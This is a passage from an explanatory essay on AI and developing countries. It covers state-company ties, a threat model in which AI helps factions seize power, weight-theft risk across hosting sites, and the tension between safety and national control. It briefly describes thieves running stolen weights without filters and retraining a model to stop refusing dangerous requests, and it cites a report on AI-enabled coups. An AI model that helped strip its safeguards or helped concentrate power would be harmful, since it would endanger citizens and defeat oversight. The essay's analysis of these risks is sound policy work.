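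Politically connected firms tend to survive, but industries with more of them grow more slowly, according to research from several countries cited by the World Bank. Governments may also have to rely on AI companies to explain the technology when regulating it. These risks are a good reason to publish contracts and hold open tenders, particularly where courts and auditors are weak, though they are not evidence of corruption in the Indian or Rwandan deals.

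Close ties between a company and a government can also affect people who never buy the product. Technology companies hold a lot of personal information, and governments increasingly ask for it. Some of these requests are legitimate, but citizens' protection depends on companies resisting excessive ones, which is harder for a company that needs the government's permits or contracts.

### Will AI-assisted seizures of power come first in poorer countries?

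A more alarming argument, made in 2026, is that people will first use AI to seize power in developing countries:

1. Whoever controls the most capable models gains growing influence over a country's economy, information and security forces.
2. A country that depends on foreign models cannot easily change or replace them.
3. The safeguards that protect people in the developer's home country don't protect people abroad.
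4. A foreign company or government may help a local faction take power in return for minerals, market access or diplomatic support.
5. Others will later copy the methods that worked, including in rich countries.

There is some evidence that safeguards are weaker abroad. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, it insisted on protection for only Americans. In Myanmar, Facebook's algorithms helped spread hate speech against the Rohingya minority before and during what United Nations investigators described as a potential genocide. The World Bank points out that Meta moderates content in only a fraction of the world's languages.

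The argument also relies on two historical examples. One is the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower that was Guatemala's largest private landowner. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began a land reform that took some of its unused land, with compensation based on the low value the company had declared for tax. United Fruit lobbied Washington, and in 1954 the CIA organised a coup that removed Árbenz.

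Historians disagree about how much United Fruit mattered in the coup, because American officials also feared communism. The US Justice Department sued the company under competition law within days of the coup, so United Fruit did not simply control American policy. The case shows that a foreign investor's interests can contribute to a coup. It provides little evidence about technology, since the CIA relied on propaganda, aircraft and a small rebel force.

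In a more recent example, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped security services in Uganda and Zambia track government opponents. In Uganda, the technicians reportedly helped officers use spyware to get into a WhatsApp group run by Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. Police then arrested Wine and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, the technicians reportedly helped the authorities find bloggers who had criticised the president.

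Huawei denied the allegations and said its own investigation had found no such activity by its employees. The newspaper found no evidence that executives in China had known about or directed the work.

If the report is right, engineers who come to support a commercial contract can end up helping to spy on the opposition. But the presidents of Uganda and Zambia already held power, and the technicians reportedly used ordinary spyware rather than advanced AI. The spying didn't guarantee re-election either, since Uganda's president won in 2021 but Zambia's lost the same year.

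The wider evidence on surveillance is stronger. At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019. According to research the World Bank cites, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI, especially after unrest, and the technology suppresses later unrest. This research supports the claim that AI can help a government stay in power, but it doesn't show that it can help a small group take power.

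*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the most likely coup plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. They might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, which could design weapons or hack into military robots without soldiers' cooperation. By contrast, a general in a poor country would probably have an older model and far fewer robots.

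Which countries are harmed first may depend on how AI is misused. AI-assisted surveillance and propaganda will probably do the most early damage in countries with weak courts and a restricted press. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* similarly lists weak institutions and recurring armed conflict among the vulnerabilities that could make AI's effects worse in the Global South. A coup that uses machines in place of soldiers, however, seems more likely to happen first in a country with both frontier AI and automated weapons.

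Coups are also more common in poorer countries for reasons unrelated to AI. Soldiers have seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2020, and they did not need frontier AI models to do it. Plotters could use AI in a future coup without it making much difference, for example by having a chatbot write their broadcasts.

The claim that these methods will spread to rich countries is the most speculative, but such a spread has a precedent. The historian Alfred McCoy argues that surveillance methods the American army developed in the Philippines after 1898 later shaped domestic security in the United States.

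The argument identifies a gap that contracts could close, though it doesn't establish that poorer countries will come first. A developer could promise that its rules against political surveillance protect Rwandans as well as Americans, and let an independent auditor check how government bodies use its models. Such terms matter even for health projects, because officials can use the same data and skills for other purposes.

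### Why more copies of a model mean more risk

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests and pass it on to others.

Each additional site that holds the model's weights is another place they could be stolen from. If every site has an independent 1% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft across *n* sites in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

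| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |

These figures are only illustrative. One badly protected site with a 10% chance of theft would be riskier than nine good ones together, so the quality of security can matter more than the number of sites. Sites in lower-income countries can be well protected. For example, a well-run cloud data centre in Mumbai may be safer than a start-up's office in California.

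A model can be misused without being stolen, because each organisation with access has employees who might abuse it and passwords that criminals might steal. This matters most for models with few safeguards, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

The partners may spend too little on preventing theft. Suppose a theft would cost them $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. A security measure that costs $50 million and cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points saves the partners only $20 million on average. They have no commercial reason to buy it, even though it saves the world as a whole $220 million on average.

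Hosted access lowers the risk because the developer keeps the weights and can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. This arrangement gives the host country less control.

| Arrangement | New opportunity for theft | What the developer can do about misuse | What the host country controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service abroad | None | Block requests and close accounts | Whether and how to use the service |
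| Hosted service on local servers | One more site | Block requests and close accounts | The same, plus where its data stays |
| Secret weights given to a local firm | One more site, which the local firm guards | Very little, except through the courts | Running and changing the model |
| Open-weight model | None, because the weights are public | Almost nothing | Running and changing the model |

Processing data locally can add some risk without adding much control. For example, when Claude runs on Amazon's servers in India, a copy of its weights is presumably there too.

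### Safety against self-determination

A country fully controls a model only if it can run the model without anyone else's permission. But then nobody outside the country can stop it from misusing the model or make sure it guards the weights well, so no contract can fully satisfy both safety and self-determination.

The conflict is mild for most of what a lower-income country needs. A model that transcribes Kinyarwanda or summarises clinic records is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and a Rwandan ministry that downloads a public model creates no new secret to steal. The conflict is much greater for the most capable closed models, particularly those that are good at hacking or biology.

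Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI could spread dangerous capabilities and make developers less careful by intensifying competition. They suggest that governments tie some benefits to compliance with safety rules and begin with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is a reasonable aim, but it requires someone to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share.

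Critics object that the countries and companies making that decision profit from keeping others out, so they can use safety as a pretext for exclusion. India's wait for Mythos 5 gave critics some reason for suspicion, since even a bank with excellent security had to wait because it was Indian.

Withholding a technology can be unfair to some people even when sharing it would be dangerous. In the late 1980s, India wanted to buy a powerful Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States refused because the machine could also have helped design nuclear weapons, and offered a less powerful one instead. India built its own supercomputer by 1991 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The American fear was reasonable, but Indian forecasters still had to manage with a slower computer.

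A safety restriction is easier to defend if it would also apply to an American organisation with the same security, and if its criteria are public and countries can meet them. It should end once an equally capable open model is available, because it then protects very little. For Mythos 5, that would mean offering Indian banks hosted access on the same terms as American ones, while keeping the weights secret from both.
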